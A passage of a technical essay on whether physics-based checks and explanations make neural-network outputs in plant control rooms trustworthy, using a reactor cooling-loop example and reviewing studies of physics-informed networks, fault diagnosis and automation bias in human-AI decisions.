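Critics can object that all four designs still depend on an opaque network, which now predicts a temperature instead of an action. D'Elia and colleagues distinguish semantic opacity, where internal values have no meaning that people recognise, from mechanistic opacity, where people cannot follow how the parts of a model produce its output. Naming the quantities addresses only semantic opacity. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) supports the objection. It used post-hoc explanations to see which parts of an image led to each concept, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

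The objection is correct about the network, but it leaves out what the operator can do with the output. An operator can check a single forecast of 322 °C against an instrument reading, but an anomaly score of 0.87 has no matching reading. Engineers can test such scores only across many cases, and only if someone records which ones turned out to be faults. If explanations are useful mainly because they help people check an answer, a forecast that people can check directly may serve the same purpose.

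Engineers can also test forecasts much more often than emergency advice. A network that predicts the outlet temperature ten minutes ahead gives them 144 separate forecasts to check each day, or about 3,000 in three weeks. These checks cannot replace emergency trials, but they can reveal a drifting sensor or a badly fitted network before an emergency.

The reply works only if the check is independent. If the same faulty thermometer supplies the network's input and the reading that the operator checks the forecast against, the forecast and the reading may agree and both be wrong. The advice must also depend on the forecast. A separate rule that chooses between forecasts guarantees this, as does a concept bottleneck without leakage, but displaying a margin next to the advice does not.

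### Decisions with no agreed physical measure

Physical forecasts are less useful when people disagree about what a good outcome is. Suppose a grid operator has to disconnect 40 MW of demand. One option cuts off 30,000 homes, and another cuts off 5,000 homes and a water-treatment works. Both keep all line flows and voltages within limits, so those quantities give no reason to prefer either option. The neural network could also predict how long each outage would last and how much clean water would be left, but somebody would still have to decide how many homes without power are as bad as a town without water.

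An optimiser can make this choice only if someone has given it weights for homes and water supply. The operator then needs to know who chose those weights and why, and temperatures and voltages will not show that. An account of the network's internal calculations would not justify the weights either. Gamble and Gao had an easier problem, because energy use and temperature captured most of what their system was meant to achieve.

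### Forecasts confirmed too late

Some forecasts can be confirmed only by the event the operator is trying to prevent. In a real loss of coolant, the fuel might be damaged before anyone could confirm a predicted cladding temperature. An airline cannot check how many flights an engine has left by flying it until it fails. The method Forest and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem, because an engineer can inspect the turbine long before the engine's predicted life ends.

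The same approach helps in the cooling loop, where a warming inlet and a falling flow raise the outlet temperature at nearly the same rate at first. After four minutes the outlet would be at 322.0 °C if the inlet were warming and 322.1 °C if the flow were falling. After ten minutes the readings would still be only 0.7 °C apart. With falling flow and a power cut that takes five minutes to work, the operator has 11 minutes to decide, so waiting for the thermometer to distinguish the causes would use up nearly all of that time. The flow meter would distinguish them much sooner, because after four minutes it would read about 238 kg/s if the flow were falling and still 250 kg/s if it were not. If the display predicted the flow as well as the outlet temperature, the operator could check that prediction against the flow meter while there was still time to act.

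## Does obeying physical law make an output trustworthy?

An instrument can confirm a forecast only when the forecast time arrives, but an equation can test it at once. In steady conditions, the cooling loop's outlet temperature has to agree with its power, flow and inlet temperature. The physics residual is the amount by which an output fails to satisfy such an equation. For the cooling loop, in megawatts,

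residual = 1.25 × (T_out − 280) − 50

where 1.25 MW per degree is the flow of 250 kg/s times the heat capacity of 5.0 kJ/(kg·K). If the network predicts an outlet temperature of 326 °C, the water would have to carry away 57.5 MW, but the plant produces only 50 MW. The residual is 7.5 MW, so either the prediction or one of the readings is wrong.

Engineers can apply an equation for a physical law during training, inside the network, in a physics model that the network corrects, or in a check on the finished output. These methods offer quite different guarantees.

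### A penalty for breaking the equation

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn from data and from known equations together. Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In words and symbols it is

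L = (1/N_c) Σ_i [residual at x_i]² + (1/N_d) Σ_j [measurement at x_j − prediction at x_j]²

The first sum covers N_c points where the software calculates the residual, and the second covers N_d points with measurements. The first sum needs no measurements, so training can apply the equation where there are no sensors.

A penalty guarantees nothing about any particular output, because training settles for a compromise. Suppose a thermometer that reads two degrees high supplies a training value of 322 °C where the heat balance gives 320 °C. If both terms are in degrees and have equal weight, the network minimises

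(T − 320)² + (T − 322)²

and learns to predict 321 °C, which matches neither the equation nor the measurement.

Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues found a similar limit in tests on the Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. They trained networks on simulations with 81, 641 and 7,121 grid points. The penalty partly corrected the errors in the coarsest data, but accuracy then stopped improving at a level set by the data. This limit, which they call a "consistency barrier", effectively disappeared with the finest data.

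Small violations can also build up when each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) studied a network that predicts how a mixture separates. A penalty alone could not guarantee that the mixture's average composition stayed constant over long runs, but correcting the output after every step kept the average exactly constant.

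### An architecture that cannot break the equation

That correction is a hard constraint, which means the output cannot break the equation. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) describes one common design, in which the network computes a raw output and a final layer adjusts it to satisfy the constraints.

Suppose the cooling loop's 250 kg/s divides between two parallel pipes, and the network estimates flows of 130 and 126 kg/s. The total is 6 kg/s too high, so the final layer subtracts 3 from each and reports 127 and 123. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer of this general kind can enforce linear constraints for every possible input. Such constraints need not reduce accuracy. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues built conservation laws into a network that represents convection in climate models (*Enforcing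 Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, 2019). The laws held to within the computer's rounding error, and the network performed as well as it did without them.

But the equation guarantees only that the two flows add up to the total, not that each flow is correct. If one of the two pipes is partly blocked, the true flows might be 170 and 80 kg/s, yet the corrected estimates of 127 and 123 kg/s would still add up to exactly 250.

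The same thing can happen in a real river basin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built a network that accounts for all the water entering a snowy basin in Colorado. They trained it only on measured streamflow, which it predicted well. But when they compared its internal water stores with independent snow data, they found that it removed the winter snow too early instead of holding it until spring. The network could make this error and still balance its water, because a water balance limits the amount of water but not when it moves.

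### A network that only corrects a physics model

In a hybrid model, the network can be limited to correcting the result of a physical calculation. The heat balance gives an outlet temperature of 320 °C, but the real pipes lose a little heat to the room. A network trained on past readings might learn to subtract 0.4 °C. If engineers cap its correction at 3 °C either way, the output will lie between 317 and 323 °C, however badly the network fails.

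*Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies this approach to machines and other engineered systems. ("Residual dynamics" here means behaviour that the physics model leaves out, not the physics residual.) According to the paper, networks designed around a conserved quantity such as energy have no natural way to represent friction, and methods that correct a network's output usually still require the network to learn all of the system's behaviour from data. A hybrid model needs to learn only the behaviour that engineers cannot write equations for.

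The cap guarantees that the output stays close to the physics model, which helps only if that model is accurate.

### A check on the finished output

The last method doesn't change the network. Separate software calculates the residual of each output and rejects the output if the residual is too large. The threshold has to allow for instrument error. A flow reading that is 2 percent off changes the calculated temperature rise by about 0.8 degrees, so a much lower threshold would reject good predictions. The check will miss errors smaller than the threshold.

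The equation also has to suit the conditions. During a power increase, some of the heat warms the pipes instead of leaving with the water. The outlet might be at 315 °C, with the water carrying away only 43.75 MW of the 50 MW produced. A check using the steady-state heat balance would reject a correct prediction of 315 °C when the operator was most likely to need it.

### When the flow meter is wrong

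The readings have been accurate so far, but suppose the flow meter reads 250 kg/s when the true flow is 200 kg/s. The network predicts an outlet temperature of 320 °C, and the residual is zero because the equation uses the metered flow. But at the true flow, the water leaves at 330 °C, which is the limit. The table compares this case with the earlier bad prediction of 326 °C.

| Method | Bad network, good flow meter (true outlet 320 °C) | Good network, bad flow meter (true outlet 330 °C) |
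|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | May still show 326 °C | Shows about 320 °C |
| Equation built into the network | Shows 320 °C | Shows 320 °C |
| Correction capped at 3 degrees | Shows at most 323 °C | Shows at most 323 °C |
| Separate check | Rejects 326 °C | Accepts 320 °C |

Three of the methods limit the damage from the bad network, but none of them warns of the bad flow meter. An operator who looks at the outlet thermometer will see 330 °C and realise something is wrong, but there is no such safeguard for a virtual sensor.

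Enforcing the equation can also make predictions worse. If the flow meter had always read 25 percent high, an unconstrained network trained on the thermometer's readings would have learned to predict 330 °C despite the error. A network with the heat balance built in could not have learned this. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this effect in river forecasting, where rainfall records are often biased. Enforcing an exact water balance appeared to make models less accurate overall. Unconstrained networks learned to allow for biases that varied by place and time, though this explained only a small part of their advantage over simpler river models. A network that has learned to offset a faulty meter will also predict wrongly once somebody repairs the meter.

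### Using several equations to find the fault

A single equation can show that something is wrong, but it takes several overlapping equations to identify the faulty reading. Engineers could add two more to the cooling loop. One would calculate the flow from the pump's speed and pressure and compare it with the flow meter's reading. The other would compare the plant's measured power with the heat that reaches the next circuit, as measured by that circuit's own instruments. Each faulty instrument would then violate a different set of equations.

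| Faulty instrument | Heat balance of the loop | Pump equation | Heat reaching the next circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow meter | Broken | Broken | Holds |
| Outlet thermometer | Broken | Holds | Holds |
| Power measurement | Broken | Holds | Broken |

With the bad flow meter, the outlet thermometer reads 330 °C and the metered flow is 250 kg/s, so the loop appears to remove 62.5 MW. But the pump equation gives a flow of 200 kg/s, and the next circuit receives the expected 50 MW. If only one instrument has failed, it must be the flow meter.

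PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, holds equations for a healthy plant and calculates a residual for each. It also stores which faults could disturb each residual, and uses logical inference to find the diagnosis. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected PRO-AID to GPT-4, a large language model. GPT-4 receives the diagnosis, along with the residuals and sensors behind it, and puts them into words.

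Dave and colleagues tested the system on a loop of liquid sodium. Staff added a false 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple, a type of electrical thermometer. About a minute later, five of the residuals stood out from measurement noise. That set matched only one fault, a failure of that thermocouple. When asked why it had ruled out the other faults, the language model answered that each would have triggered a different set of residuals.

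This explanation is more reliable than one from a language model that makes the decision itself, because an engineer can check it against PRO-AID's stored equations. The language model had more freedom when it interpreted sensor statistics. It correctly judged a neighbouring thermocouple to be normal even though it had just remarked that the readings were becoming less consistent, and no physical equation supported that judgement. The experiment covered only one deliberately introduced fault and did not test whether the explanations helped operators.

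### How well the residual predicts the error

In the cooling loop, one equation determines one temperature. Predicting airflow around a wing is much harder because the network has to give the velocity and pressure at thousands of points. In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) tested whether the physics residual still reveals bad predictions in this setting. For each prediction, they compared the average residual of the equations for steady, turbulent flow with the prediction's true error.

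On the most accurate network, the rank correlation between residual and error was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in the same order. Across three types of network, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. In a further test, which averaged the predictions of five networks on 200 cases, the residual was good at identifying the tenth of cases with the largest errors. A randomly chosen case from that tenth had a larger residual than a randomly chosen other case 87 percent of the time. Rejecting the 10 percent of cases with the largest residuals improved the average error by 67 percent as much as rejecting the 10 percent with the largest errors would have.

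Jabbary and Ghanavati also measured how much the five networks disagreed. This measure uses no physics and did slightly better than the residual, separating the worst tenth from the rest 89 percent of the time. Combining the two raised the share of the possible improvement from 67 to 91 percent. But running five networks takes nearly five times as much computation as running one, while the residual check takes about a millisecond, so the residual is still a useful, quick warning.

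The residual was much worse at locating errors within a prediction than at ranking whole predictions, with a point-by-point correlation of only about 0.2. For wing angles outside the training range, its correlation with error fell to 0.31 on the weakest network, although adding a learned correction step raised it to 0.75.

### Why minimising the residual is not minimising the error

Even if a large residual signals a large error, reducing the residual may not improve a prediction. Jabbary and Ghanavati had a second network correct a prediction repeatedly. After three rounds, the error in one component of velocity had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, but the residual had risen from 0.11 to 0.54. This result comes from a single trained network, and the correcting network had learned to match the true flow, not to reduce the residual. The experiment therefore shows only that error and residual can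 move in opposite directions.

Their residual-floor theorem explains why. In a simple version, suppose the cooling loop's pipes lose 0.5 MW to the room and the heat balance ignores this loss. The water then carries away 49.5 MW, and the true outlet temperature is 319.6 °C.

| Predicted outlet | Actual error | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 319.6 °C | 0 | −0.5 MW |
| 320.0 °C | 0.4 degrees | 0 |
| 326.0 °C | 6.4 degrees | 7.5 MW |

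The residual correctly marks 326 °C as a bad prediction. But a program that minimised the residual would change the right answer, 319.6 °C, to 320 °C. The theorem writes the residual R of any prediction as approximately

R ≈ r* + L e

where e is the prediction's error, L is how strongly the residual responds to errors, and r* is the residual of the true solution. This last term is the floor. When the error is large, L e is much bigger than r*, so the residual rises and falls with the error. Near the true solution r* dominates, and the residual says little about the error. Minimising the residual leaves an error of

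e = −L⁺ r*

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, which for a single number just means dividing by it. In the cooling loop, L is 1.25 MW per degree and r* is −0.5 MW, so the remaining error is 0.4 degrees.

The floor was substantial for the wings. The true flows had an average residual of 0.19, partly because the grid was too coarse to capture the thin layer of slow air next to the wing. A uniform stream of air, unaffected by the wing, had a residual of exactly zero, partly because the residual left out the condition that air is still at the wing's surface. When Jabbary and Ghanavati included that condition, the uniform stream still scored better than the true flows.

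Some errors have no effect on the residual. The flow equations depend on differences in pressure, so adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged. An operator who needed to know whether a pipe was close to its pressure limit would get no warning from this check.

The theorem does not rule out every correction based on residuals. If the equations hold exactly for the true solution, the floor is zero. The residual can also be used to screen corrections. Jabbary and Ghanavati accepted a learned correction only if it did not raise the residual, scaling it down where necessary, and the accepted correction reduced the error in 89 percent of cases.

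### Low residuals and good scores can favour the wrong network

Engineers who choose between networks by their residuals can also go wrong. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, compared 64 pairs of networks on problems that combine a main equation with a second relation defining one variable in terms of another. One network in each pair had the second relation built in, and the other was only penalized for breaking it. In 53 pairs (83 percent), the penalized network had the lower residual on the main equation but broke the second relation, so choosing by residual would have selected the worse network. The penalty was very weak, with a weight of 0.001, and Musah expects the problem mainly under weak penalties.

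Musah also biased a network towards placing vortices at four chosen points in a fluid. Its output passed every physical check, even after Musah removed the force that was supposed to drive the flow. About 95 percent of the swirling motion remained without that force, so the pattern had come almost entirely from the built-in bias.

A low residual can also be misleading, depending on how engineers calculate it. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) considers properties that change abruptly at a boundary, as thermal conductivity does between two materials. A residual calculated only at separate points inside each material misses what happens at the boundary, so a network can reach a low residual while solving a different problem from the intended one.

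Accuracy scores have a similar weakness. Chakraborty and Chen (2026), in *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, used laboratory measurements to compare networks that forecast the flow around a wing section. One network had a lower error in velocity than the reference network (10.2 percent against 12.1 percent) but a higher error in the energy of the fluctuations (65 percent against 53 percent).

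Deliberately weakening the reference network's predicted fluctuations slightly improved both error scores, even though it cut the total fluctuation energy from 82 to 76 percent of the measured value. Another network greatly reduced the velocity error without clearly worsening the fluctuations. The study covered 23 recordings of one wing shape. Better scores and better physics can therefore go together, but engineers have to measure both. For instance, an operator worried about metal fatigue needs to know how widely a temperature swings as well as its average.

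Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, found the same mismatch in how networks use their inputs. For a simple wave, they could calculate which starting points should influence a later one. A more accurate network, with an error of 2.77 percent, reproduced this pattern noticeably worse than one with an error of 3.00 percent.

One remedy is to test how a network responds to changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed such tests for river models in *HydroTuring*. They showed that accuracy scores are not enough, because a model with a hidden loss of 15 percent of its water still scored 0.93 on a standard measure of fit to streamflow, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.75 counts as very good. Many of their tests therefore run a model twice with one input changed. For example, warmer air over the same rain should reduce the river's flow, and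 a storm must not affect the days before it.

The same idea works for the cooling loop. A network that always answers 320 °C satisfies the heat balance at normal flow. If an engineer lowers the flow input by 10 percent, the correct answer rises to 324.4 °C, and it becomes obvious that the network isn't responding to the change.

Physics-based models did only slightly better than AI models on these tests, passing 76 percent of those that applied to them, compared with 74 percent. One flood forecasting network failed 6 of its 11 tests. Most failures concerned responses to changes or impossible values for stored water, not the long-term water balance. A network can be checked this way only if it outputs enough physical quantities, and nearly half of the model and test combinations produced no result because the models did not report the quantities needed.

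### Checking explanations against physics

If a system gives an operator only a yes or no, there is no quantity to check against a physical equation. Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks*, tried checking the explanation instead. Their system predicts whether a proposed route for light through a fibre-optic network will carry a good enough signal. It uses boosted decision trees, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

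The method picks out the least certain predictions and calculates SHAP attributions for each. It then checks the four most influential inputs. At least one must be a known cause of signal loss, such as route length, and its effect must be in the right direction. A very long route, for example, should not count in favour of approval. The four attributions together must also support the decision. If any condition fails, the system defers the decision to a person or a cautious fallback.

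On the first of two datasets, Ayoub and colleagues' method inspected the least certain 2 percent of predictions and deferred 0.55 percent of all decisions, which reduced the rate of false approvals by 83 percent. Deferring all of the inspected predictions reduced false approvals by 79 percent and automation by 2.06 percent. Comparing versions that defer about the same number of decisions is fairer than this comparison, which makes the explanation check look much more efficient.

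| Dataset and method | Decisions deferred | Change in false approvals | Change in false rejections | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, explanation check | 0.55% | −83% | +0.4% | 0.19% |
| First, defer the most uncertain | 0.51% | −44% | −55% | 0.23% |
| Second, explanation check | 0.52% | −37% | +0.5% | 0.17% |
| Second, defer the most uncertain | 0.54% | −24% | −27% | 0.27% |

For the same loss of automation, the explanation check caught more false approvals, while deferring the most uncertain cases also caught many false rejections and gave slightly better overall accuracy. The explanation check is the better choice if approving a bad route is much worse than rejecting a good one, as Ayoub and colleagues believe. But its advantage may come largely from concentrating on approvals, and they did not compare it with deferring only the uncertain approvals. They also did not test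 the physical rules separately from the requirement that the attributions support the decision, so it is unknown how much the physical rules contributed.

### Errors that obey the law

Physical checks are good at catching outputs that contradict the plant's other readings, like the prediction of 326 °C. With enough overlapping equations they can also catch a faulty sensor, and tests that change one input can catch a network that responds in the wrong way. They miss errors too small to distinguish from instrument noise or the equation's own approximations, faults that affect all the relevant readings together, and errors in quantities the equations don't determine, such as how the flow divides between two pipes.

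Physical laws constrain forecasts the least, because many different futures obey them. If the flow stays at 250 kg/s, the heat balance gives an outlet temperature of 320 °C in ten minutes. If the pump slows and the flow drops to 190 kg/s, it gives 332.6 °C, which is over the limit. Both forecasts have a residual of zero. To choose between them, the operator needs evidence about the pump, such as its vibration readings or the network's record of predicting pump failures.

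## Do explanations help people catch a network's mistakes?

Physical checks miss some mistakes, such as a forecast that wrongly assumes a failing pump will keep running. Supporters of explanations expect them to help here, because an operator who sees a network's reasons may notice that they are bad. Researchers have tested this idea in many experiments, but few of the participants were operators.

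The results appear to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different outcomes. Some researchers ask people how much they trust the system. Others count how often the person and the system together reach the right decision. Fewer count how often people reject wrong advice, which is the operator's job.

Joint accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer mistakes, as in the earlier example of an operator persuaded to follow more of a network's advice. It equals

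accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the share of advice that is right, r is how often people follow right advice, and w is how often they replace wrong advice with the right answer. When most advice is right, accuracy depends far more on r than on w.

### Small average effects

In the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) statistically combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text, and weak is correct on their own scale. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, so the result mainly concerns what people say about a system.

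Even that small effect does not always appear. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice, and two kinds of explanation changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system. Participants were also almost as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right. On a seven-point scale, those who saw no explanation averaged 5.70 when it was wrong and 5.86 when it was right.

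The best summary of joint accuracy is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It reports each effect as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People given AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 higher than people with no help, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. But they scored only 0.09 higher (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people given the advice alone, enough to reach about the 54th percentile of that group, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

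Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its methods distorted the result, such as unclear assignment of people to groups or the removal of participants after the experiment began. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in the 17 studies with low risk, 0.11 in the 12 with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with high risk. Without the four high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero.

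The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show how the inputs would have to change to alter the output.

Haag's meta-analysis has two limits that matter for control rooms. It covers only tasks with right and wrong choices, which excludes numerical estimates such as a temperature. It also combines gains from following right advice with gains from rejecting wrong advice, so its combined figure of 0.09 doesn't show whether explanations help people catch a network's mistakes.

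### How wrong advice misleads experts

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on over-reliance, with 19,774 participants. Because they chose studies of over-reliance, their review is better evidence of what increases over-reliance than of how common it is.

Expertise only partly protected people from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues, wrong automated readings of heart traces cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from 85 to 42 percent.

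Explanations have often failed to help people catch a network's mistakes. In a study of 92 radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heatmaps on mammograms improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The overall differences between groups were not significant, however. The radiologists seemed to concentrate on the highlighted areas and neglect the rest of the image. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

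In a study of 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made users think for themselves by having them decide first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked and trusted them less, so choosing a design by users' trust ratings would have favoured the less effective one. Kupfer and colleagues found that warning people about possible AI errors made them check more carefully, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

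Cabitza and colleagues found that people who decided before seeing the AI's answer sometimes clung to their initial judgement, or became complacent when the AI agreed with it. An alternative is to hide the AI's answer altogether. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers helped people on the 46 questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

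Other medical studies have had mixed results. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in August 2026 in which clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Digital Health Insights, apparently covering the same study, reports that the written explanations could persuade people with no clinical knowledge, while trained clinicians were more likely to use them to question their own decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a clear benefit from explanations.

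The form of the explanation may account for some of this variation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 images. Written explanations led to over-reliance, but text combined with a heatmap was the most useful display, possibly because the text named a finding and the heatmap showed where to look for it. Correct advice made people's decisions worse when its explanation was largely incorrect.

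### Diagnosing faults on a spacecraft

Spaceflight experiments come closer to an operator's work. On a long mission, messages to and from mission control take longer to arrive, so an AI agent may be the crew's first source of help in an emergency. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to study such agents.

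*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's later experiment with 30 participants. The researchers assigned each participant to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Participants then diagnosed faults in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers recorded correct diagnoses and time taken, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, confidence and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on).

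Performance, trust, confidence and situation awareness were all higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on trust. Taken at face value, it is worrying that explanations affected trust more clearly than accuracy did.

The small sample supports the finding about explanations better than the finding about accuracy. Every participant worked both with and without explanations, and comparing 30 people's results across the two conditions gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation. But each person used an agent of only one accuracy level. If the groups were equal, each had ten people, and the difference between two groups would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment could therefore have missed a fairly strong effect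 of accuracy on trust.

It is also unclear whether performance improved because participants rejected more wrong diagnoses, accepted more right ones or worked faster. Haag left out experiments in which the same people used several displays, because what they learn in one session can affect the next. In a study of similar size, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with different amounts of explanation, and more explanation did not always improve their trust or their diagnoses.

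A follow-up study, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether explanations help when an agent's diagnosis is uncertain. Participants diagnosed simulated faults with an agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described in words how likely each diagnosis was. In the other, it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, and the fuller explanations were especially helpful in those cases.

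This is encouraging, because an operator's judgement is most useful in uncertain cases. But the fuller explanations included both justifications and numerical likelihoods, such as "55 percent" instead of "likely", and either may have helped participants. A version with numbers and no justifications would have separated these effects. The experiment also compared the two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it cannot show how either compares with none.

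### Tests with working operators

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with eight control-room operators from a copper mine and six from a paper-pulp mill. The dashboard predicted the concentration of copper in a separation process at the mine and kappa, a measure of pulp quality, at the mill. It also showed how much importance the network gave to each sensor.

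Most operators did not understand the importance display at first. Once they did, it helped them find sensors worth examining. But several thought an important sensor was one that would cause the forecast value to change, so the display confused them when it showed that past kappa was important for predicting future kappa. In the mine, the network also used the day of the month, which has no chemical meaning. The researchers concluded that feature importance alone was not enough.

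To make sense of a forecast, the operators compared sensor trends and looked for causes, as they normally do. They made little use of figures on the accuracy of past forecasts, and some mistook the displayed error bands for limits the process should stay within. A few said they would trust the network less if its predictions did not come true. This is a physical check on the output that does not require understanding the network.

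Power-plant operators were more positive about a ranking of sensors. For *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each, and the operators rated the ranking the most helpful part of the fault-finding dashboard mentioned earlier.

The dashboard may have been more popular because of how it calculates its ranking. Its network, an autoencoder, is trained to compress and then reconstruct the readings of a normally running plant. When something is wrong, it reconstructs values closer to normal than the actual readings. If the outlet of the cooling loop reads 326 °C and the network reconstructs 320 °C, the gap is six degrees. The dashboard adds up these gaps for each sensor over the period of the fault and ranks the sensors by total, largest first.

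This ranking therefore shows where the plant differs from what the network expects in normal operation. An operator can select a sensor, compare its actual and expected readings on a chart and send a colleague to look at the equipment. The ranking in the mine showed how heavily a forecasting network weighted each input, which operators cannot check in this way. This may explain the different reactions, but the tasks differed too. Both studies relied mainly on operators' opinions, so neither shows whether operators would have rejected a false alarm or a bad forecast.

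### Written reasons and confidence figures

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that participants caught. The participants were students with backgrounds in science and engineering, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer both times. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 34 percent of the time both before and after they saw its explanation.

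The second experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI, and another saw only its answer. The other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave to each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

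Students caught 16.2 percent of the errors (13 of 80) with written explanations and 37.5 percent (30 of 80) with probabilities. However, the differences among the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). If the displays had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in 18.

A bigger weakness of the comparison than its p-value is that the two groups saw output from different models. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that is now nearly two years old, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for this kind of puzzle. The groups also saw different puzzles, because the researchers had to choose ones that each model got right or wrong in the required proportion. One model's mistakes may therefore have been easier to spot.

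The third experiment reversed the ranking. Eighty students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had GPT-5's answers to the questions, and 60 percent of those were again correct. The table includes the two visual-puzzle groups for comparison.

| Task and display | Followed right advice | Caught errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
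| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, AI-written explanations helped students follow correct advice and catch errors. Overall accuracy was significantly higher with these explanations than with any other display. The evidence on caught errors is a little less certain because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for both outcomes, probably by a copying mistake. Even with the best display, students missed more than half of the errors.

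The visual puzzles also show why overall accuracy can be the wrong measure. Suppose students behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time. By the formula above, they would score about 81 percent with written explanations and 74 percent with probabilities. The written explanations would look better, even though students who saw them caught fewer than half as many errors as students who saw probabilities.

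### An explanation as something to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that could account for many of these differences. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that how faithfully it describes the AI's reasoning matters much less.

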